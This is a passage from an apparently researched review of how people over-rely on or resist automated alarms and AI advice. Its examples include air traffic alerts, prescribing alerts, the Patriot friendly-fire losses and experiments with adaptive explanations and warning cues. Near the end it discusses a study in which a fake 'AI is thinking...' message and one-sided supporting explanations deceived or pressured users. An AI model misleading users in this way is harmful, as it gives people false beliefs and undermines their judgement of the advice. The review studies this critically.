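People are much less likely to ignore alarms they can check. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler also reviews, participants supervised a simulated chemical plant whose alarms were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms, they ignored many of the less accurate ones. When they could, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But even when they could check, they ignored more alarms if the researchers made their other task harder.

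Air traffic controllers can usually check whether an alert is true, because they are already watching the aircraft on a screen. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Across five US facilities, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

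This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect in that job, though a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small one. It doesn't show that the effect is harmless elsewhere in aviation. A companion paper, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), notes that some aircraft collisions have been attributed partly to the cry-wolf effect.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a system in use in West African airspace in 2023 and found that 313 of its 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. In 229 cases the alert involved only one aircraft, usually because the system had combined its radar and satellite-based positions badly and treated it as two. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 27% said they simply suppressed the alerts, and the other 73% said they examined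 each one before acknowledging it.

None of the alerts led to an incident. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts and used other, more accurate alerts. But only two alerts in 11 months were true, so suppressing alerts had very few chances to cause harm. The controllers' habit of dismissing alerts might be harmless for years and then contribute to a collision.

Hospital staff report more trouble. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a finding that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and staff sometimes disabled the alarms. A nurse with several patients may have to walk to another room to check an alarm, so Manzey's results suggest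 nurses would ignore more alarms than controllers do. Self-reports can't show how many ignored alarms were real, though.

### Are doctors wrong to override alerts?

Prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated from earlier studies that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug combinations.

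Many decisions to override alerts are right. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* reports a study in which two reviewers examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended changing a dose because of a patient's kidney function. According to EHRIntelligence, researchers judged only 12.5% of those alerts appropriate, but judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. The doctors were usually right, even though a 100% override rate looks like complete disregard for safety.

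If the researchers' judgement holds for all 37,100 alerts, about 3,500 of the overrides were mistakes. The study reported by Becker's found 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the overrides in that study but accounted for more than half of these events. Some of the difference in rates may be because the inappropriate overrides involved more dangerous drugs.

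O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so the overall override rate is a poor measure of under-reliance. It is also unclear whether every override should count as rejecting the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, but their most common reason was that they would measure the pressure again.

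A high override rate also doesn't prove *alert fatigue*, in which people stop engaging properly with alerts because too many appear or too many are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure it. They argue that doctors with alert fatigue would override different kinds of alerts at similarly high rates, whereas selective overriding suggests that doctors are still judging each alert, even if sometimes badly.

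Doctors were selective in this way with alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk. That reasoning could be wrong in some cases, but it isn't reflexive dismissal.

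Acceptance of this painkiller alert stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established starting level. The data show no lasting fall in acceptance, but they don't show which responses were appropriate.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Operators can also respond too readily to a false alarm. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misclassified coalition aircraft in two friendly-fire incidents that killed three people.

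Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the Patriot missile system was in semi-automatic mode in some of its friendly-fire incidents, meaning that the system identified threats but a person decided whether to fire. An operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target, so human approval did not protect against the system's error.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews, because they have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust the system. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also blamed the software, displays and operating procedures. Kahn and colleagues call the crews' behaviour automation bias. Under the stricter definition by Jovchevski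 and colleagues, it would count as automation bias only if the crews could have checked the classification against other evidence, and Kahn and colleagues don't describe what evidence the crews had.

Teaching crews to doubt automated systems also has dangers. The US Navy's similar Aegis system relies more on sailors to identify aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The system's output could have corrected the crew's false alarm.

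### Why most detections may be false

A reliance detector might have stopped a Patriot crew from confirming a false target, but it would also have interrupted crews who were right to fire. How often this happens depends on the base rate, as it did with the mammogram marks. Suppose operators over-rely on an AI in 2% of decisions, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In 1,000 decisions:

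- 20 involve over-reliance, and the detector flags 16 of them.
- 980 do not, and the detector wrongly flags 98 of them.

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would improve this only slightly, to 20 of 118 (17%). Raising the specificity helps much more, as the second row of this table shows. The detector's sensitivity is 80% in every row.

| Decisions involving over-reliance | Specificity | True detections per 1,000 decisions | False detections per 1,000 decisions | Flags that are right |
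|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 1% | 90% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 20% | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, so it can't be more common than the AI's errors. If an AI is right 99% of the time, even an operator who accepts every recommendation over-relies in only 1% of decisions. The same detector's flags would then be right only 7% of the time. As an AI improves, a detector needs higher specificity to keep the same share of its flags correct.

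The last row resembles an experiment with many deliberate errors. If 67% of a detector's flags are right in such an experiment, only 14% would be right in live work, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Developers should therefore calculate this percentage at the base rate they expect in live work.

*Base-rate neglect* is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians sometimes mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is right. A manager who hears that a detector catches 80% of over-reliance could make the same mistake and conclude that a flagged operator is 80% likely to be over-relying.

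An AI can make base-rate neglect worse if its training data contain too many examples of something rare (*class imbalance*). Von Felten and colleagues compared an AI trained on too many dengue cases with one trained on balanced data, in an experiment on colds, influenza and dengue fever. They expected people who understood the base rates to diagnose colds most often and dengue least often.

The unbalanced AI strengthened people's neglect of base rates and made it harder for them to learn when to rely on it, whereas the balanced AI reduced that neglect and helped people improve over time. The study had only 46 lay participants and used an unfamiliar tropical disease, so the size of these effects in professionals is uncertain. But the result suggests that operators can't be expected to correct an AI that warns too often about rare dangers, because they may make the same error.

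### When is an interruption worth it?

A detector that is usually wrong can still be worth using if the errors it catches are serious enough. Suppose that, for a given decision:

- *p* is the probability that the operator is over-relying.
- *C* is the cost of a needless interruption.
- *L* is the loss if nobody catches the error.
- *e* is the chance that interrupting prevents the error.

Interrupting prevents an average loss of p × e × L. It is needless with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C. The system should interrupt when the first amount is larger:

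p × e × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + eL)

Suppose a needless interruption wastes one minute, an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes, and interrupting prevents half of the errors. Interrupting is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. A flag that is right 14% of the time is well above that threshold. In 1,000 decisions, the interruptions would prevent harm equal to losing 800 minutes and waste 98 minutes, even though about six out of seven were needless.

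The detector misses four cases of over-reliance among 886 unflagged decisions. An unflagged decision therefore has about a 0.5% probability of over-reliance, which is too low to justify an interruption.

This detector is useful only when eL is between about six times C (98/16) and about 220 times C (882/4). Below that range, even flagged decisions are not worth interrupting. Above it, every decision is worth interrupting, so a compulsory check on all cases would be better than a detector.

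The formula assumes that an interruption does no harm when it is needed. If every interruption does harm C, the threshold becomes C / (eL), which is almost the same as the original threshold when eL is much larger than C.

C can also be high when the stakes are high, so higher stakes do not always justify more interruptions. A Patriot crew that stops to reconsider a real missile may be killed by it. If a needless pause would do as much harm as an uncaught error, and pausing prevents half of the errors, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. A needless interruption can also persuade an operator to reject a correct recommendation, so C should include that risk as well as the time lost.

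The benefit also depends on how often the interruption prevents an error, so the design of the interruption matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the interruption prevented only one error in 20, the threshold in the one-minute example would rise from 2% to 17%, and the detector's flags would no longer be worth acting on.

### Why the cost of interrupting rises

An operator who rechecks six or seven cases and finds only one problem may start to dismiss the prompts without looking. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. A needless interruption therefore wastes a minute and also makes later interruptions less effective.

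Suppose the 98 needless interruptions in the first 1,000 decisions reduce e from 0.5 to 0.3 for the next 1,000. The detector still finds 16 cases of over-reliance, but the interruptions now prevent 4.8 errors instead of 8. The extra 3.2 errors do harm equivalent to 320 minutes, or about 3.3 minutes for each needless interruption, which raises C from one minute to 4.3.

With C at 4.3 minutes and e at 0.3, the threshold rises from 2% to about 12%, so flags that are right 14% of the time are barely worth acting on. If the damage lasted 2,000 decisions, C would be about 7.5 minutes and the threshold about 20%. The detector would then do more harm than good, even though each interruption seemed worthwhile when judged alone.

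The size of this effect has to be measured in each workplace. The hypothetical fall from 0.5 to 0.3 might be too large for people like the air traffic controllers, who kept responding to true alerts, and too small for an overworked nurse. Drivers face a similar problem with nuisance warnings.

The same calculation applies to the AI's own alarms. A hospital could approve 50 new drug alerts because each would prevent more harm than it caused if used alone, and still make patients less safe by approving them all.

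### Who sets the values?

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed problem, even if nobody has written it down. A designer who chooses a threshold of 2% is treating the loss that an interruption would prevent as 49 times as bad as a needless interruption.

The company that makes the system or the organisation that buys it often decides how to weigh false alarms against misses. Diack and colleagues say that the developers of the West African air traffic system designed it to produce false alarms rather than risk misses. Authorised users could adjust the separation limits that triggered an alert, but this would not have fixed most of the false alerts, which came from the way the system combined its position data. In the Patriot case, the Army's doctrine and training influenced how quickly crews accepted a classification, so the Army had partly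 made the decision long before the crews began their shifts.

People who know the work can sometimes improve the rules that trigger alerts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied software that checked prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists changed the dosage rule for children using a nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of this spray, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray did not go ahead, which suggests most doctors accepted the new rule.

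A manufacturer may fear blame for a missed danger more than it fears annoying its users. The operator has to deal with most of the interruptions, while a patient or passenger usually suffers most from an uncaught error. Because their interests differ, none of them is well placed to set the alarm threshold alone. An organisation can measure how much time interruptions take and how often they change a decision, but weighing a doctor's lost minutes against a patient's injury is an ethical judgement. The organisation should at least state the ratio it has chosen between the two, so that others can challenge it.

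### Graded warnings

Making a warning more forceful when an error is more likely or more dangerous can limit the damage from false alarms. The Shanghai software has three warning levels, and for each level Tang and colleagues counted the flagged prescriptions that the hospital did not issue.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
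| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The differences are very large, but they don't show that doctors paid more attention to stronger warnings, because a mandatory block stops a prescription whether or not the doctor agrees with it. The results also varied with the kind of problem flagged. Across all warning levels, 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency were not issued, compared with 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis.

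The software could also be wrong. Of the 1,089 prescriptions that doctors gave a reason for keeping and pharmacists reviewed in time, pharmacists approved 868 (80%). Blocking all of those prescriptions would have counted as a great success in the table.

For a reliance detector, each level would need its own threshold. Suppose again that an uncaught error does 100 minutes' worth of harm. A compulsory recheck that takes five minutes and prevents 80% of errors has a threshold of about 6% (5/85). A prompt that takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) and prevents 10% of errors has a threshold of about 1% (0.1/10.1). But if operators usually ignore the prompt and it prevents only 1% of errors, its threshold rises to about 9% (0.1/1.1), higher than that of the recheck.

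### Showing how likely a warning is to be right

A *likelihood alarm* shows how probable the danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent. This should help operators decide which warnings to check first, but the experiments that Schuler reviews gave mixed results. In a 1988 study of six people by Sorkin and colleagues, an alarm with four levels helped more than an ordinary alarm only when the participants' other task was difficult. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, a likelihood display for spotting enemy submarines changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from harmless objects.

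The effect of telling operators how accurate an aid is seems to depend on which probability they see. Wang and colleagues tested an aid for identifying soldiers in combat, a task close to the one at which Patriot failed. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. People relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how often its identifications were right. By contrast, Bagheri and Jamieson found no improvement when they told people an aid's sensitivity, the share of real problems it detected. To work out how likely a particular warning was to be right, an operator would also need the base rate and the false-alarm rate.

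People can more easily work out how likely a positive result is to be right when they are given counts instead of probabilities. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems that required this calculation. The physicians succeeded in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients. Even with counts, they failed more than half the time. It would be simpler to give operators the answer directly, for example by telling them that 14 out of 100 similar flags are right.

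Such honesty could also backfire. In Schuler's experiment, people who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who did not, but if a detector is usually wrong, adjusting faster might mean ignoring it sooner. Some of Bliss's participants ignored every alarm when 25% were right, and 14% is even lower. If the likelihood varied between cases, operators would have a better reason to keep checking, because they could dismiss a flag with a 3% chance of being right and still take one with a 40% chance seriously.

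## How should an interface respond to over-reliance or resistance?

When an operator seems to be relying too much or too little on an AI, the interface can warn them. It can also change what the operator sees, how quickly or in what order they work, which cases the AI handles, or who else checks the decision. Each change can apply to every case or only when a reliance detector detects a problem.

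| What changes | Applied always | Triggered by a detected state |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | The screen always displays the AI's reliability | Reasons against the advice appear when trust is high |
| Pace | Every recommendation arrives after a delay | The operator must pause when trust is high |
| Order of steps | The operator always answers before seeing the advice | Only operators who miss planted errors must answer first |
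| Division of work | The operator handles some kinds of case alone | The AI withholds uncertain answers from people who over-rely |
| Who else reviews | A second person checks every dangerous case | A second person checks the cases a detector flags |

Measures that always apply need no detector, but they slow down everyone, including operators already doing well. For someone making 300 decisions a day, a 10-second pause before each one adds 50 minutes a day. Triggering the pause for one decision in ten adds five minutes, but the pause will sometimes come at the wrong moment.

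Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies they reviewed, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. In the most promising experiments, the interface adapted to people's trust in the AI, but people had to report that trust themselves.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether it could reduce over-reliance on AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove.

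Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds. The results did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
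| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy, and people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with no AI. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. That drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

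Buçinca and colleagues also reported that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from 2% to 11% among these people, and from 3% to 6% among everyone else. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove.

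Later results have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply with an AI's help. Those who had to write their own reply first used less of the AI's text, but its false statements still lowered the quality of their replies. Answering first also did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026).

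The heart-sound trial suggests one reason for this. As the AI got worse, the physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Forming a view first does little to prevent over-reliance when an operator takes every disagreement with the AI as evidence of their own mistake.

The wording of a prompt may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group got a prompt asking what the plan took for granted, another got a prompt asking what would happen if an important step changed, and a third got both.

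According to the paper's abstract, the prompt about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, it was significantly better than only the what-if prompt, and was not significantly better than no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback. But in that analysis people were also more accurate on plans with errors, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the prompt improved accuracy.

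Using both prompts together also did not significantly reduce over-reliance, although people rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone. Designers therefore can't choose between prompts just by asking operators which they find helpful.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an interface should give different help when users' trust is low than when it is high. A simulated AI advised laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing fictitious patients.

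Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI accepted more of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high (26% against 8%) and rejected more of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low (68% against 40%). Some of this difference may arise because some doctors generally accept advice and others don't, rather than because each doctor's trust changes from moment to moment.

In the next experiments, the interface responded to each person's latest trust rating, out of 10. If trust was below 5, it added a *supporting explanation*, three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer. If trust was above 8, it added a *counter-explanation*, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The ranges in the table cover doctors and laypeople, including laypeople whose AI was overconfident.

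| Explanation | When it appeared | Effect on the main error | Effect on accuracy at those moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

Using both supporting explanations and counter-explanations gave the best overall results. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people lost trust in explanations after seeing too many misleading ones, and looked less closely at counter-explanations that were always shown.

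Adaptive explanations also worked when a real language model helped laypeople with the science questions. At low trust, under-reliance was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without them. At high trust, over-reliance was also lower with them, but people still accepted 42.4% of wrong answers, compared with 56.4% without them.

Pauses gave mixed results in a test that included only laypeople. Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the interface instead displayed "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before giving the advice, and this did not help. People shown supporting explanations also could not answer until 15 seconds after the advice appeared, so some of the explanations' benefit may have come from the extra time.

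These experiments also lacked a group that saw explanations at random moments, so the adaptive version may have worked better than the constant one partly because its explanations were rarer. The comparisons at low and high trust were not fully randomised, because an explanation could change a person's later trust ratings and therefore which of their decisions were included in each comparison.

The most important limitation for live work is that people's own reports of trust triggered the help, rather than a sensor or other detector. The estimators that Srinivasan and Thomason tested separately could not reliably identify high or low trust. Asking for a rating after every decision is feasible in a 30-question experiment, but a radiologist reading hundreds of images would probably soon stop answering carefully.

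High trust may also be reasonable if the AI is far more accurate than the operator. In that case, a counter-explanation could make the operator doubt good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability instead of using fixed thresholds.

### Warning cues when the operator would do better alone

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) looked at what people chose to do instead of measuring their trust. In their method, a person over-trusts a system when they rely on it for a task they would probably do better themselves. The interface then gives a *trust calibration cue*, a signal that prompts the person to reconsider.

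They analysed results from 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could leave the inspection to the drone or examine the image themselves. The drone was 90% accurate at first, but a storm reduced its accuracy to 50%. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

A cue appeared if someone relied on the drone during the storm and had done so for at least one of the previous two inspections. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

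| Group | Inspections done by hand in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue did not significantly change their behaviour in the storm, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become less reliable. The written message worked best, perhaps because it referred directly to the choice the person had just made.

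The differences in the share of correct results were not statistically significant, but they were about what one would expect from the change in behaviour. People who inspected an image themselves in the storm were right about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the drone. Someone who inspected 63% of the images themselves should therefore get about 74% right (0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.50), and someone who inspected 22% should get about 58% right. The written message did significantly improve people's ability to distinguish damaged roads from sound ones.

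The method depends on knowing whether the person or the machine is better at the current task. The researchers knew this because they controlled the drone's accuracy and had designed images that people could judge fairly well. A hospital might know how accurate its AI and its radiologists are on average for each type of tissue, but not which is right about a particular shadow on a scan.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another method, Pred-RC, which decides when to show a cue by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the AI with and without the cue. Showing cues selectively is meant to limit the workload that constantly watching them can add. The CRiDiT chatbot by Ding and colleagues responds to apparent over-trust or under-trust by warning the user and giving the language model a new instruction. This could help if the chatbot has judged the user correctly,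 but its comparison of trust and trustworthiness is unreliable and could trigger the wrong response.

### Choosing how much information to show

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* describes an interface that shows more or less information depending on a person's estimated trust and workload. People searched simulated buildings in which gunmen were present half the time. A robot recommended light or heavy armour for each building and was right 70% of the time. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds.

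The interface could show the recommendation alone, add a bar with the robot's danger reading, or add the bar and seven thermal images. It estimated trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose the display expected to give the highest total reward:

total reward = w × reward for good decisions + (1 − w) × reward for quick responses

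At *w* = 0.50, it never showed the thermal images because they took too long to examine. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when it estimated that trust was very high, so that people would look at the evidence instead of simply following the robot.

The images were valuable because, without them, people would have done better to reject every recommendation of light armour, even though 70% of those recommendations were right. With a 30% chance of gunmen, wearing light armour would take 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour.

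In tests with 197 people, the adaptive interface led to better but slower decisions than the recommendation alone, and to faster but worse decisions than always showing the images. Always showing the danger bar was also a compromise between speed and accuracy. At *w* = 0.91, the adaptive interface led to better but slower decisions than the bar, so the results do not show that adapting to each person was better overall than a well-chosen fixed display.

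It is also doubtful that the interface was tracking trust. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust rejected it more than 99% of the time, so "high trust" meant little more than accepting the recommendation.

### What helps with resistance?

Supporting explanations have the best evidence as a response to resistance, because they reduced under-reliance among both doctors and laypeople when trust was low. But they can only help people who still look at the AI's advice, so they would not have helped the general practices that stopped using their AI stethoscopes. If the extra steps put doctors off, removing those steps would be a better remedy than arguing for the AI.

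There is only weak evidence that showing an AI's track record wins over doubtful operators. Schlicker and colleagues told every physician in their trial that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but the physicians rejected some of its correct answers even when it was working well. The trial had no group without this information, so the accuracy figure might have reduced resistance without removing it.

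A good track record can also cause over-reliance when the AI gets worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have made the physicians doubt their own judgement instead of the AI. An interface should therefore show recent results for similar cases, if it has them, rather than a single figure from before the system went into use. Even current information may not be enough, since the drone's reliability indicator barely changed behaviour without a cue.

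Letting people adjust the AI's output can also help, as the follow-up study by Dietvorst and colleagues showed. For example, a radiologist could redraw the outline of a suspected tumour or change its suspicion score instead of having to accept or reject the whole result. The hospital could then see which part of the recommendation the radiologist disagreed with, which a rejection alone wouldn't show.

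But adjustments can make a correct recommendation worse. The ear specialists who overruled their AI were often wrong, and giving them more ways to change its output might have led to more errors. A hospital could limit the size of adjustments or ask for a second opinion on large ones, as long as operators can still reject advice that is completely wrong.

### Giving the work to someone else

When the drone was no better than chance, the interface could have stopped offering automatic inspections instead of warning people about them. Reassigning work this way is simpler than changing an operator's trust, but both require knowing whether the operator or the AI does the task better. Swaroop and colleagues tested a version of this approach in their puzzle experiment by withholding uncertain AI answers from people who over-relied on them, which helped only those people.

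The operator can also take over too much. If a hospital withheld the AI's advice on every difficult scan, radiologists would lose its help when they most needed it. It makes more sense to withhold advice on the types of cases where the operator has been more accurate than the AI.

The interface can also send some decisions to a second person. If two reviewers would each accept 40% of the AI's errors and they judge independently, both will accept only 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4). The benefit could be much smaller if the second reviewer sees the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

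A second reviewer may not notice a gradual decline in the AI's performance either. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect faults across many patients than a doctor who sees one patient at a time under pressure. Hospitals and developers could monitor changes in how often the AI diagnoses a condition, or in its results for particular groups of patients. This would not catch every error, but it could reveal a failing system before each doctor had to discover the problem alone.

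### When the response causes new errors

An intervention that makes operators more sceptical can improve their reliance scores and still lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose an operator disagrees with an AI 100 times, the AI is right in 80 of those cases, and a strong warning reduces over-reliance from 50% to 30% but raises under-reliance from 10% to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
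| Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Total errors | 18 | 22 |

The operator makes four more errors after the warning, even though the sum of the two error rates falls from 60% to 50%. Srinivasan and Thomason used this sum as one of their measures, but they also reported that accuracy improved, so their adaptive explanations did not have this problem. Over-correction can do more damage when the AI is better, because there are more right recommendations to reject.

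An intervention can also distort the system's later estimates of the operator's state. If a doubtful operator sees a supporting explanation and accepts the next few recommendations, an estimator that infers trust from acceptance may rate trust as too high and trigger counter-explanations. A forced pause can lengthen response times, which the estimator may treat as a sign of higher workload. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* acknowledges a related problem. Its model was trained on data from people who saw a fixed amount of information, so it could not account for the effects of rapid changes between displays.

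Extra effort is another possible drawback, although the experiments do not show that it is inevitable. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but no more difficult. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between people with and without prompts. The sessions lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show whether operators would start clicking through the same prompts after a month.

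### Is it manipulation?

An interface that presents the best case for the AI's advice whenever someone doubts it may help them judge the advice or may pressure them to accept it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments, a language model wrote a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. When the simulated AI was wrong, a sceptical doctor therefore saw a plausible argument for the wrong diagnosis.

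The "AI is thinking" message was more clearly deceptive, because it was meant to suggest deeper reasoning when the AI did no extra work. Even if the message had improved people's decisions, it would have done so by giving them a false belief about the system.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a standard from earlier automation research that helps explain the objection. Under this standard, trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust produced by a false progress message doesn't meet the standard, even if the AI is good, because the message would look the same if the AI were useless. Trust based on accurate information about the AI's past errors does meet it, because that information would change if the AI's performance did. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) likewise argues for matching trust to a system's real abilities instead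 of only trying to increase it.

The company that designs the interface may have other priorities. It might want users to accept more recommendations because that makes the product look useful. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company making an AI for doctors might instead worry more about over-reliance, for which it could be liable. That company might encourage too much doubt, and patients could be harmed when their doctors reject good advice.

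Showing everyone the same information can also distort their judgement. Doctors became less accurate when they were always shown explanations supporting the recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. An interface could also let operators open the arguments for and against any recommendation, whichever it shows first. It is unclear whether adaptive explanations would work as well if people knew why they were seeing them.

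A more practical test is to compare acceptance of right and wrong advice, as RAIR and RSR do. If an explanation supporting the advice raises acceptance of both equally, it has probably just made people more willing to agree. A company that reports only higher accuracy has therefore not shown that its interface helps people judge the advice.

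## How do cars monitor drivers who rely on automation?

Millions of cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a driver supervises. A radiologist who receives a recommendation decides whether to act on it, but these cars act by themselves, and the driver has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. Many of the cars therefore check whether the driver is paying attention, and respond within seconds if not. They measure signs of inattention, such as eyes off the road or hands off the wheel, rather than what the driver believes about the car.

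Inattention is easier to detect than a wrongly accepted recommendation. *Partial automation* controls steering and speed but requires constant supervision, so looking away for too long is a fault even when the car is driving perfectly. The monitor therefore needs no ground truth about whether the car is driving correctly. Ideally, it detects complacency before the automation makes an error that the driver would miss.

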